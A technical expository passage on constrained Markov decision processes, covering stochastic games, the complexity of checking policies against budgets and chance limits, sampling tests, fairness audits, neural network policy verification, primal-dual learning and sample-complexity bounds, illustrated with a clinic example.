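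If the opponent's behaviour is fixed and known, it is part of the environment, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. This simplification fails when the opponent adapts while the agent learns. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists this case among the supposed correspondences between games and MDPs that fail, because the environment changes as the opponent learns. The planner therefore has to solve a stochastic game, in which each position belongs to the agent, the opponent or chance. If the players move in turn and see everything that has happened, the game has perfect information.

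Some adversarial rules are easy to handle. To guarantee that the agent never enters a forbidden state, the planner works backwards from the forbidden states, marking every position from which the opponent or chance can force the agent into one. This takes time proportional to the size of the game. Maximising the probability of success or the average reward over an unlimited time has proved harder. Anne Condon showed in 1992 that the basic version, in which the agent tries to reach a target, is in NP and also has short proofs for "no" answers, which made NP-hardness unlikely. But for more than thirty years nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm.

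Two results from late 2026 settled the question. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from early October, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. The exponent in their running time grows like a power of the logarithm of the input length. At the end of November, Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in two-player zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information.

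The key is a faster way to find a fixed point. Let $v_i$ be the value of the game from position $i$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it satisfies

$$v_i=\operatorname{opt}_j\,\big(r_{ij}+\gamma v_j\big),$$

where "opt" is a maximum at the agent's positions, a minimum at the opponent's and an average at random ones. Applying the right-hand side again and again brings any initial guess closer to the true values, but each round reduces the error only by the factor $\gamma$. Questions about an unlimited future can need a discount factor as close to 1 as $1-2^{-100}$, and then the number of rounds is astronomical.

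*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) includes a search adapted from OpenAI's November work on linear programming. The search proposes a list of values and checks only whether the right-hand side would raise or lower each one. It uses this to find the fixed point to any required accuracy, in time polynomial in the number of positions and the number of digits. A discount factor of $1-2^{-100}$ adds about a hundred binary digits to the problem instead of $2^{100}$ rounds. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026) explains that sufficiently accurate values for discounted games also give exact solutions to games about reaching a target.

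Lu and colleagues achieve a stronger result for any fixed number $k$ of random positions, an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the digits. The algorithm replaces one random position with an ending of unknown value $x$, solves the simpler game, and looks for the $x$ that equals the average value of the positions that could have come next. Each position removed this way roughly squares the running time, doubling the exponent in their bound. With no random positions, the algorithm is strongly polynomial. Parity games without chance can be translated into mean-payoff games, so they now have a polynomial-time algorithm too.

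Combining the game with the automaton for a temporal logic rule gives a stochastic parity game. In 2008, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger showed how to translate such games into mean-payoff games in polynomial time. The planner can therefore find the strategy with the best guaranteed probability of obeying the rule in time polynomial in the game and the automaton. In this respect, an opponent who moves in turn no longer makes the problem computationally harder. The automaton can still be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, as it can without an opponent.

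Games are harder to solve when both players move at once, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the optimal probabilities can be irrational. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) reports that finding exact optimal strategies is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, and nobody knows how many digits that comparison can require. Approximating the values of discounted games avoids this problem. Applying their equations repeatedly again converges to a fixed point, so the search that Lu and colleagues describe works for these games too.

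Budgets remain a problem even when the players take turns. A budget that must hold in every run can be added to the state, but this makes the game larger. If there is no opponent, a linear programme is enough to decide whether an agent can guarantee a combination of limits on expected totals. Taolue Chen and colleagues proved in *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* (2013) that with an opponent this problem is PSPACE-hard, and undecidable if the agent may not randomise.

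## Checking whether a given policy obeys a constraint

Checking a proposed policy is easy, by definition, for problems in NP. Many constraints on policies fall outside NP, and for some of these, checking one policy is as hard as finding a good one. *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability* (Perrier, 2021) distinguishes finding an algorithm that meets an ethical standard from proving that a given algorithm meets it, and either can be computationally hard.

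### Average costs

If the model lists every state and the policy depends only on the current state, checking a limit on average cost takes one system of linear equations. Let $C(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards. Then

$$C(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big(c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,C(s')\Big).$$

There is one equation per state, and Gaussian elimination solves them in about $|S|^3$ arithmetic steps. Take the version of the clinic in which the next patient comes from group A with probability 0.8 after a treatment and 0.2 after a deferral. If the clinic treats everyone from A and nobody from B, each treatment costs 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the equations are

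$$C_A=1+0.9\,(0.8\,C_A+0.2\,C_B),\qquad C_B=0.9\,(0.2\,C_A+0.8\,C_B).$$

Their solution is $C_A\approx6.09$ and $C_B\approx3.91$. If the first patient is equally likely to come from either group, the average is 5. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives a treatment share of 0.5, which just meets the clinic's budget.

Solving a similar system of linear equations gives the policy's whole occupancy measure. Any constraint that is a simple formula in the occupancies can then be checked by substitution. This includes non-convex constraints, such as parity between groups of variable size, for which optimising is much harder than checking. The variance of a total reward can also be computed by solving linear equations for the mean and the mean square, although finding a policy with low variance is NP-hard.

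### Chance limits on a total

Suppose three patients have booked operations of 3, 5 and 8 hours. Each independently turns up with probability 1/2, and the surgeon operates on whoever comes. The average workload is half of the 16 booked hours, or 8 hours. Finding the probability that the surgeon finishes within 8 hours requires checking the combinations of patients who might turn up. Five of the eight equally likely combinations fit (nobody, each patient alone, and the two shorter operations together), so the probability is 5/8. With thirty patients, there are over a billion combinations.

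Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, proved that checking a chance limit for a fixed policy is among the hardest problems in a class called PP (PP-complete), even when the process never returns to an earlier state. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely. A typical NP problem asks whether at least one setting of some switches obeys a list of rules, and the corresponding PP problem asks whether more than half of all settings do. Nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that most settings obey the rules. PP contains every problem in NP, so checking one policy against a chance limit is at least as hard as finding the best deterministic, memoryless policy under an average limit.

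As in planning, the difficulty comes from long numbers. If every operation lasts a whole number of minutes, the checker can keep a table with the probability of each total up to the budget. Adding a patient whose operation lasts $k$ minutes changes the entry for total $c$ to

$$p_{\text{new}}(c)=\tfrac12\,p(c)+\tfrac12\,p(c-k).$$

Totals above the budget can share one table entry, because a total that exceeds the budget can never fall back under it. For thirty patients and a 480-minute day, filling the table takes fewer than 15,000 updates. But a budget of a billion fits in only thirty binary digits, and its table would need a billion entries.

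An almost-sure limit avoids the problem because only the largest possible total matters, which here is 16 hours. In a process with a fixed number of steps, the checker can find this total by working backwards through the states.

Chance limits are even harder to check when a process can return to earlier states. Haase and Kiefer showed that checking is then at least as hard as deciding whether a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, ends in a positive number. Computing that number may be impractical, since squaring 2 thirty times gives more than 300 million digits. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) later placed the problem in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes built on PP that lies inside PSPACE. Finding a policy that meets a chance limit is PSPACE-complete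 when states cannot repeat, and complete for exponential time when they can and the condition may combine several inequalities on the total.

The difficulty of checking a risk constraint depends on the risk measure. A squared deviation expands into terms whose averages are easy to compute, but an absolute deviation does not. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) proves that comparing the mean absolute deviation with a threshold is PP-hard, even for a fixed policy and a process without repeated states.

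*The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) shows that a computer can calculate, to any chosen precision, the probability that a discounted total passes a threshold. This is enough for most purposes, unless the probability is extremely close to the permitted limit.

### A billion states on one form

Thirty yes-or-no variables, as on the clinic's form, produce too many states to solve even the linear equations for an average cost. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) studies models that avoid listing the states. For each action, these models use a small decision tree per variable to give the probability that the variable will be true at the next step. In their example, an attempt to build a sand castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is already a moat and 1/4 if there is not.

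Average costs become hard to check. Suppose the first step sets each of the thirty variables by a coin toss, and the second step costs 1 if the variables obey some list of rules and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of settings that obey the rules, so deciding whether it exceeds 1/2 is the PP problem about switches.

Littman and colleagues measured a plan by its probability of reaching a goal, and considered only plans no longer than the description of the model:

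| Plan | Model | Checking a plan | Finding a good enough plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | List of states | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| With loops | List of states | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Without loops | Compact | PP-complete | complete for NP with PP checks |
| With loops | Compact | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

"NP with PP checks" means guessing a plan and then solving a PP problem to check it. In the last row, checking a plan is no easier than finding one.

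Some compact models have a structure that avoids the blow-up in the number of states. If thirty hospital beds are interchangeable, the checker needs only the number of occupied beds, which gives 31 states instead of a billion. If thirty variables form ten separate groups of three, and neither the dynamics nor the policy links the groups, the checker can use ten models of eight states each. It can then compute average costs that add up over the groups with ten small calculations. Even a one-line rule that links all the groups can destroy this structure. A fixed policy may also reach only a small part of the state space, and the checker can ignore the rest.

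### How many runs are enough

Simulating a policy still takes little computation in a compact model. As Littman and colleagues note, a program can generate the next state one variable at a time, so thirty variables take thirty weighted coin tosses. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states.

Suppose a policy violates a limit with probability $p$ in each run, independently of the other runs. The probability of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs this probability to be at most 5% when $p=0.001$:

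$$0.999^n\le0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx2{,}994.2.$$

If 2,995 independent runs produce no violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's violation rate is below 0.001. The 95% describes the test, not the particular policy: a policy with a violation rate of 0.001 or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. For a small threshold $p$, the number of runs needed is about $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$ and $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$.

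The test also rejects many acceptable policies. A policy that violates the constraint once in 2,000 runs on average is twice as safe as required, but has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a violation. If the tester decides in advance to allow one violation, the test needs about 4,740 runs. Testing for a limit of one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation, and no finite number of runs can prove that a violation is impossible.

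The PP-hardness results concern exact comparisons with a threshold, so they are consistent with estimating probabilities by sampling. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. But if the permitted probability is 0.5 and the true one is 0.500000001, telling them apart would take on the order of $10^{18}$ runs. For most safety decisions, allowing a small margin on the limit avoids this difficulty.

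The assumption of independence is harder to avoid. A thousand robots crossing the same corridor on the same afternoon share its lighting and crowds, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent runs. Simulated runs support claims about the real corridor only as far as the simulator matches it.

### Tests on old records

A clinic may want to know that a new policy is safe before trying it. It can check this using records from an old policy, provided the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take. The usual technique, importance sampling, weights each record by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's.

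Suppose the clinic has been tossing a fair coin to decide whether to treat each patient, and now wants to treat 80% of group A and 10% of group B. A recorded treatment of someone from A gets a weight of $0.8/0.5=1.6$, and one from B gets $0.1/0.5=0.2$. In a typical record, the clinic treats someone from A on a quarter of days and someone from B on another quarter. The estimated share of treatment days under the new policy is $0.25\times1.6+0.25\times0.2=0.45$, which is below the capacity of 0.5.

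A high-confidence test adds a margin for bad luck. If $n$ independent weighted costs lie between 0 and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

$$\text{true average}\le\text{estimate}+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

Here $b=1.6$. With 1,000 days of records, the upper bound is 0.512 and the new policy fails the test. With 2,000 days and the same estimate, the bound is 0.494 and the policy passes.

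Philip Thomas and colleagues built learning algorithms around such tests in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019). The user states a limit and the highest acceptable probability of breaking it. The algorithm chooses a candidate using one part of the data, tests it on the other, and returns no solution if the test fails. In an application to simulated insulin dosing, the limit concerned dangerously low blood sugar. Keeping the data separate is essential. If a designer tries twenty unsafe policies in independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the probability that at least one passes is 64%.

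Long runs are a serious problem for this method because the weights multiply at every step. If the old policy chose between two actions by coin toss on each of twenty days and the new one is deterministic, only about one recorded run in a million matches the new policy throughout, and that run has a weight of 1,048,576. Qiang Liu and colleagues (2018) avoided the product by estimating the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. That ratio is enough to check limits on averages but not chance limits, because occupancies do not determine how costs combine within a run. Yash Chandak and colleagues (2021) gave high-confidence bounds on the whole distribution of the total, which cover chance limits and variance, but their weights also multiply over the run. Stephen Giguere and colleagues (2022) extended fairness tests to cases where the mix of people changes after deployment.

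### Searching for a group that loses out

Suppose half of each group at the clinic is young and half is old, and the clinic treats exactly the young patients from A and the old patients from B. The treatment rate is then 50% for A, for B, for the young and for the old, yet the clinic never treats young patients from B. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar example to argue for checking combinations of attributes as well.

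They define the unfairness towards a group as $\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the group's share of the population and $\beta$ is the gap between its treatment rate and the overall rate. For young patients from B this is $0.25\times0.5=0.125$. The factor $\alpha$ prevents a policy from failing the audit because of chance differences in tiny groups, but it also weakens those groups' protection. If a group makes up 1% of patients and never receives treatment, its unfairness is only 0.005 when the overall rate is 50%, so the policy would pass with a tolerance of 0.01.

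With $d$ yes-or-no attributes, there can be $2^d$ groups. The data needed to estimate all their rates grows only in proportion to $d$, so the main obstacle is computational. An auditor can check every combination of ten attributes, but not the roughly $10^{15}$ combinations of fifty.

Searching for the worst-treated group is equivalent to learning to predict the clinic's decisions. Suppose the overall treatment rate is 1/2, and somebody predicts "deferred" for everyone in a disadvantaged group and "treated" for everyone else. The share of correct predictions is exactly

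$$\tfrac12+2\alpha\beta.$$

For young patients from B it is 0.75. A more accurate rule therefore identifies a more unfairly treated group, and if no rule beats guessing, no group that such rules can describe is at a disadvantage. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent in this way to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that beats guessing when it's possible that no rule fits perfectly. Learning theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method solves this task on all data, even for rules as simple as "young and from B and living alone".

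The equivalence is also useful in practice, because ordinary learning methods often succeed even where no guarantee exists. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to audit and train classifiers on real data about communities and crime, with groups defined by 18 attributes. If such a method finds a mistreated group, anyone can confirm the result by counting, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

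*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that auditing remains hard even if the auditor doesn't have to identify the unfairly treated group, but gives polynomial-time methods for some well-behaved data distributions. The auditor can test whether the data resemble such a distribution. If they do, an audit that finds no violation amounts to a guarantee that there is none.

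### Policies inside neural networks

A neural-network policy calculates its action from numbers such as position and speed, so there is no finite table of states to check. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the methods by whether they cover single decisions or whole runs. A typical claim about single decisions is that a robot never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading within a given distance of "obstacle ahead".

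Many networks consist of units that output $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of their inputs. If we fix which units output zero, the network is linear and the claim is easy to test. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, and the general problem is NP-hard.

Modern verifiers combine rough bounds with branch-and-bound. Suppose a network sets a robot's speed to $y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ for a sensor reading $x$ between −1 and 1, and the speed limit is 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding these bounds shows only that $y\le2$. The verifier then splits the range at $x=0$. In each half, one term is zero and the other is at most 1, so $y\le1$ and the limit holds.

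The competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives an idea of the sizes involved:

| Network | Parameters | Claim to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice is acceptable for given ranges of five inputs |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The safety conditions hold at every point of a state space with two to six dimensions |
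| Image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to one or more pixels |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because the claims about the largest network concern small changes to a single image, while those about the certificates cover every possible state. For the aircraft networks, verification originally took from seconds to days, and the competition now allows 116 seconds per claim. In a separate test on image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, even the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 claims within 1,000 seconds each.

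A bug in a verifier can cause it to certify an unsafe network as safe, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. A team at Stony Brook University wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers use exact real numbers in their proofs, while the deployed network uses rounded ones, and this difference can affect whether a proof holds when an output lies very close to the limit.

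Measuring how much of the state space leads to unsafe actions is harder than finding one state that does. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of a small collision-avoidance network. A sampling method found 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

A collision can result from many individually acceptable moves, so proofs about single decisions do not rule it out. One way to prove that the agent reaches its target safely with probability at least $\rho$ over a whole run is to find a certificate, a function $V$ that assigns a non-negative number to each state. $V$ must be at most 1 where the run starts and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in unsafe states. Until the agent reaches its target, the expected value of $V$ must also fall by at least a fixed amount at every step. If the agent enters an unsafe state with probability $q$, those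 runs contribute at least $q/(1-\rho)$ to the expected value of $V$. That expected value starts at no more than 1 and can only fall, so $q\le1-\rho$. The steady fall also prevents the agent from wandering forever, so it reaches the target safely in the remaining runs, which have probability at least $\rho$.

To check these conditions, a verifier divides the state space into cells and bounds how much $V$ can vary within each. *VeRecycle* (2025) illustrates the method on a square with sides of length 3. Cells 0.01 wide would divide it into 90,000 pieces, but a six-dimensional space with the same spacing would have about $7\times10^{14}$. High safety levels require smaller cells because they make the certificate steeper. For $\rho=0.999999$, it has to rise from 1 to a million. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues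 (2024) use a neural network to represent the certificate's logarithm, which rises only from 0 to about 14. They consistently proved success probabilities as high as 99.9999%, a level that would take about three million runs without a failure to establish by sampling. These proofs assume that the model of the system's dynamics is accurate.

Policies with memory are harder to verify because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on the network's internal state. The verifier must consider every internal state that a real history could produce, and cannot easily exclude the others. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates violation rates instead. It found rates of about 1% in a 4-by-4 navigation grid and 13% in an 8-by-8 grid, although the policies had performed well in training. Marzari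 and colleagues list transformers, the networks behind today's language models, among the open problems. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) also describes large policy models as a bottleneck, and reports a trend towards weaker, probabilistic guarantees.

The size of the network matters much less if the environment has a manageable number of states. The checker can then query the network for its action in each state the policy reaches and analyse the resulting process, without examining the network's internals. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to language models that choose an action from the current state alone. For an average cost, the checker then solves the same kind of system of linear equations as for the clinic.

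## Optimising under constraints in large and unknown environments

The linear programme for a constrained MDP requires every transition probability and a complete list of states. A clinic seldom knows exactly how its decisions affect who turns up next, and it may have too many states to list. In such cases, a learning algorithm improves the policy, often a neural network, from experience. Most such algorithms maximise a single reward, so the usual way to impose a constraint is to build it into that reward.

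### Raising and lowering prices

Primal-dual methods give each constraint a price, or Lagrange multiplier, as in the dual of the exact linear programme, but they find the price by trial and error. In each round, the algorithm trains the policy on the reward minus the priced cost, as in an ordinary MDP. It then measures the policy's average cost $C(\pi_t)$ and updates the price:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_t+\eta\,(C(\pi_t)-d)\},$$

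where $d$ is the budget and $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while there is slack.

Suppose the clinic has a capacity of 0.4 and uses a step size of 1. When the Lagrange multiplier is between 0.6 and 1.0, the clinic's best policy is to treat everyone from A and nobody from B. When the multiplier is above 1.0, its best policy is to treat nobody.

| Round | Price | Best policy at that price | Share of treatment days | Next price |
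|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | only A | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | only A | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | only A | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.95 | only A | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.05 | nobody | 0 | 0.65 |

The cycle repeats after round 5. Over the five rounds, the clinic treats patients on 40% of days and gains 0.40 per day, which is optimal. But four of the five policies exceed the capacity by a quarter, and the other treats nobody. A smaller step size keeps the Lagrange multiplier closer to 1.0, but the policy still switches between the same two extremes.

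For this reason, many convergence proofs cover only a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this requires storing every policy, and that the constraint then holds only on average over the random choice.

Small policy updates can make the instability worse. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyses a simple game in which one player tries to raise the product of two unknowns and the other tries to lower it. If both players adjust their unknowns at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}$, which is always above 1. Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is the strength of the interaction. With $\alpha\sigma=0.1$,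 a thousand steps multiply the distance by about 145, even though the average over the steps can approach the solution.

### Making the final policy comply

According to *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), researchers instead want a guarantee for the last policy that covers several constraints and does not weaken as the number of states and actions grows.

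One remedy is to add a small bonus for randomness, $\tau$ times the entropy of the action probabilities. At each price there is then exactly one best policy, and it changes smoothly with the price. In the clinic, the best probability of treating a patient from A becomes

$$p_A=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

The formula for B has 0.6 in place of 1. With $\tau=0.1$ and a price of 0.89, the clinic treats about 75% of A and 5% of B. This uses all of its capacity and gives a benefit of 0.39, so the bonus lowers the benefit by about 0.01. With $\tau=0.01$ the loss almost disappears, but the policy becomes much more sensitive to the price. Raising the price from 0.986 to 0.996 cuts the treatment rate for A from 80% to about 60%, so the algorithm has to find the price more accurately and take smaller steps.

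Lu and colleagues combine this bonus with a small penalty on large prices. Their bounds depend on how often the algorithm updates the policy before it changes the price again:

| Policy updates per price change | Gradient evaluations for error $\varepsilon$ | Factor for ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 3,200 |
| 2 | $1/\varepsilon^{2.75}$ | 560 |
| 3 | $1/\varepsilon^{2.375}$ | 240 |
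| Enough to solve each MDP almost exactly | $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ | 100 |

The figures leave out logarithmic factors and assume exact gradients. In the first three rows, the algorithm must also start from a nearly optimal policy for the initial Lagrange multiplier. Unlike most earlier guarantees for the last policy, these apply even when the process cannot start in every state, as with a robot that always starts at its charger. In a test with two actions, an earlier primal-dual method kept oscillating, while Lu and colleagues' method converged to the optimum with no constraint violation.

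Li and colleagues anticipate the next change with a correction called optimism. In their experiments, the update to the Lagrange multiplier replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. If the policy was over its limit by 0.3 in the last round and by 0.2 in this one, the multiplier rises as if the excess were only 0.1. Its rise therefore slows before the policy reaches the limit, which damps the oscillation.

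Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the oscillation instead. They include the Lagrange multiplier in the agent's state, train a policy that can respond to any value of it, and keep updating it after deployment. If each round in the table were a week, the clinic would treat all of A for four weeks and close for the fifth, which keeps it within capacity in the long run. That may be fine for a fuel budget, but it is hard on patients who arrive in the fifth week.

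### The duality gap

For any nonnegative Lagrange multipliers, the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is an upper bound on the reward of any policy that satisfies the constraints. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such bound and the best reward achievable under the constraints. If the gap were large, we could learn little about the constrained problem even from the best multipliers.

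In a finite model, the duality gap is zero because the problem is a linear programme. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the same for continuous states and actions within a bounded region. The theorem requires that all rewards are bounded and that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin (Slater's condition).

Reward is not a concave function of the policy, so the proof considers how the best achievable reward changes as the constraint limits tighten. Given the best policies for two different sets of limits, there is a policy whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs. This policy earns the average of the two rewards and meets the average of the two sets of limits. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, which together with Slater's condition implies a zero duality gap.

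A neural network usually cannot represent every policy. Suppose that for every policy, the network can represent one whose action probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total in each state. If $P^\star$ is the best permitted reward without this restriction and $D_\theta$ is the lowest upper limit that prices give for the network's policies, then

$$P^\star\ \ge\ D_\theta\ \ge\ P^\star-\big(B_0+B\,\|\lambda\|_1\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

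Here $B_0$ bounds the reward per step, $B$ bounds the constraint terms, and $\|\lambda\|_1$ is the sum of the optimal Lagrange multipliers for the problem with slightly tighter limits. If $B_0 = B = \|\lambda\|_1 = 1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the loss is at most 2, while the total reward can reach 100.

This result concerns the value of the dual problem, which can be much higher than the reward of any permitted policy in the class. If the clinic with capacity 0.4 considers only deterministic policies, a Lagrange multiplier of 1.0 still gives an upper limit of 0.40 on the reward. But the best permitted policy treats nobody and earns no reward, so the gap is 0.40.

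Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common neural network policies are too restricted for their theorem, because the network outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. For example, suppose a robot should pass a pillar on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A single bell curve of steering angles cannot represent this policy, because it would peak straight ahead, toward the pillar.

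An experiment tested the theory on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the algorithm found the exact optimal policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap almost vanished. When it took a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly. Forcing the agent to act identically across blocks of neighbouring squares widened the gap, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

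### Small violations and none at all

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the number of observations matters as well as the number of calculations. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. Let $e$ be the permitted loss of average reward per step. Let $z$ be the slack, the largest margin per step by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the required numbers of samples are

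$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)\,e^2}\ \text{ if violations up to } e \text{ are allowed},\qquad \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)\,e^2z^2}\ \text{ if none are}.$$

If small constraint violations are allowed, the number of samples needed is the same as for an MDP without constraints. With 100 states, two actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.01$, this is 200 million samples, or a million for each state-action pair. Ruling out violations takes 100 times as many samples with a slack of 0.1, and 10,000 times as many with a slack of 0.01.

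To see where $z^2$ comes from, suppose the learner tightens the budget by a margin to allow for errors in its estimated model. The margin must be at least as large as the error in the estimated cost, and each unit of margin can reduce the reward by as much as about $1/z$. To lose no more than $e$, the learner must keep the margin below about $ez$ and estimate the cost to that accuracy. Since ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the samples, the number of samples grows with $1/(ez)^2$. Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If even the safest policy only just meets the limit, the slack $z$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

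*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) also uses this limit on the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The safest policy satisfies the constraint with slack $z$, so at the optimal $\lambda$ the Lagrangian adds at least $\lambda z$ to its reward. The total cannot exceed the best reward that the constraint permits, which is at most 1 per step, so $\lambda\le1/z$. When there are several constraints, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines slack as the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy all of them at once. Two constraints that are each loose on their own may therefore leave almost no slack together.

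Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude from the zero duality gap that constrained learning is no harder than unconstrained learning, apart from the fairly simple task of finding the Lagrange multipliers. This is true of the number of samples needed if the policy may violate the constraints slightly, but not if it must satisfy them fully.

A real robot cannot jump to an arbitrary state to sample it, so it must learn by acting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) covers this setting, with episodes of $H$ steps. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ now denote error and slack over a whole episode. The agent needs about $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if small violations are allowed and $|S||A|H^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ if none are. Both match the known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, so by this measure learning without a simulator is no harder.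 The result covers one constraint and a finite set of states.

Even the stricter guarantee holds only with high probability, and it covers only the average cost of the mixture policy that the algorithm returns at the end. Policies used earlier in training may exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues also bound the total violation during training, but they let later episodes under budget cancel earlier ones over budget, which makes sense for spending but not for injuries.

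For long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds that the number of samples depends on error and slack in the same way, with measures of how slowly the process settles replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) determines the number of simulator samples needed for MDPs without constraints up to a constant factor, but the bounds for constrained problems are still slightly less precise because they contain logarithmic factors.

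### Few samples can still mean many calculations

Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm collects all its samples first and then solves a series of ordinary MDPs in the estimated model, one for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. The number of MDPs is of order $1/e^4$ if small constraint violations are allowed and $1/(e^2z^4)$ if not. For $e=0.01$ and $z=0.1$, both come to about 100 million, ignoring constants.

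If there are few states, a planner could instead solve one linear programme for the estimated model. But for an arbitrary solver, Vaswani and colleagues' bound is larger by a factor of $|S|$, even when small violations are allowed. Solving the long series of MDPs therefore gives a better guarantee from the same data. Liu and colleagues' algorithm needs even more computation, because it solves a series of this kind in every episode.

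Faster methods can find the Lagrange multipliers when there are only a few constraints. For one constraint, the algorithm can use bisection. If the best policy at the current multiplier violates the constraint, the right multiplier is larger; otherwise, it is no larger. Twenty rounds narrow the range of possible multipliers by a factor of about a million. For several constraints, *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Lavrik-Karmazin et al., 2023) uses a cutting-plane method, which removes the part of the remaining region that the violations at the current multipliers rule out. An entropy bonus then allows the algorithm to recover a single final policy.

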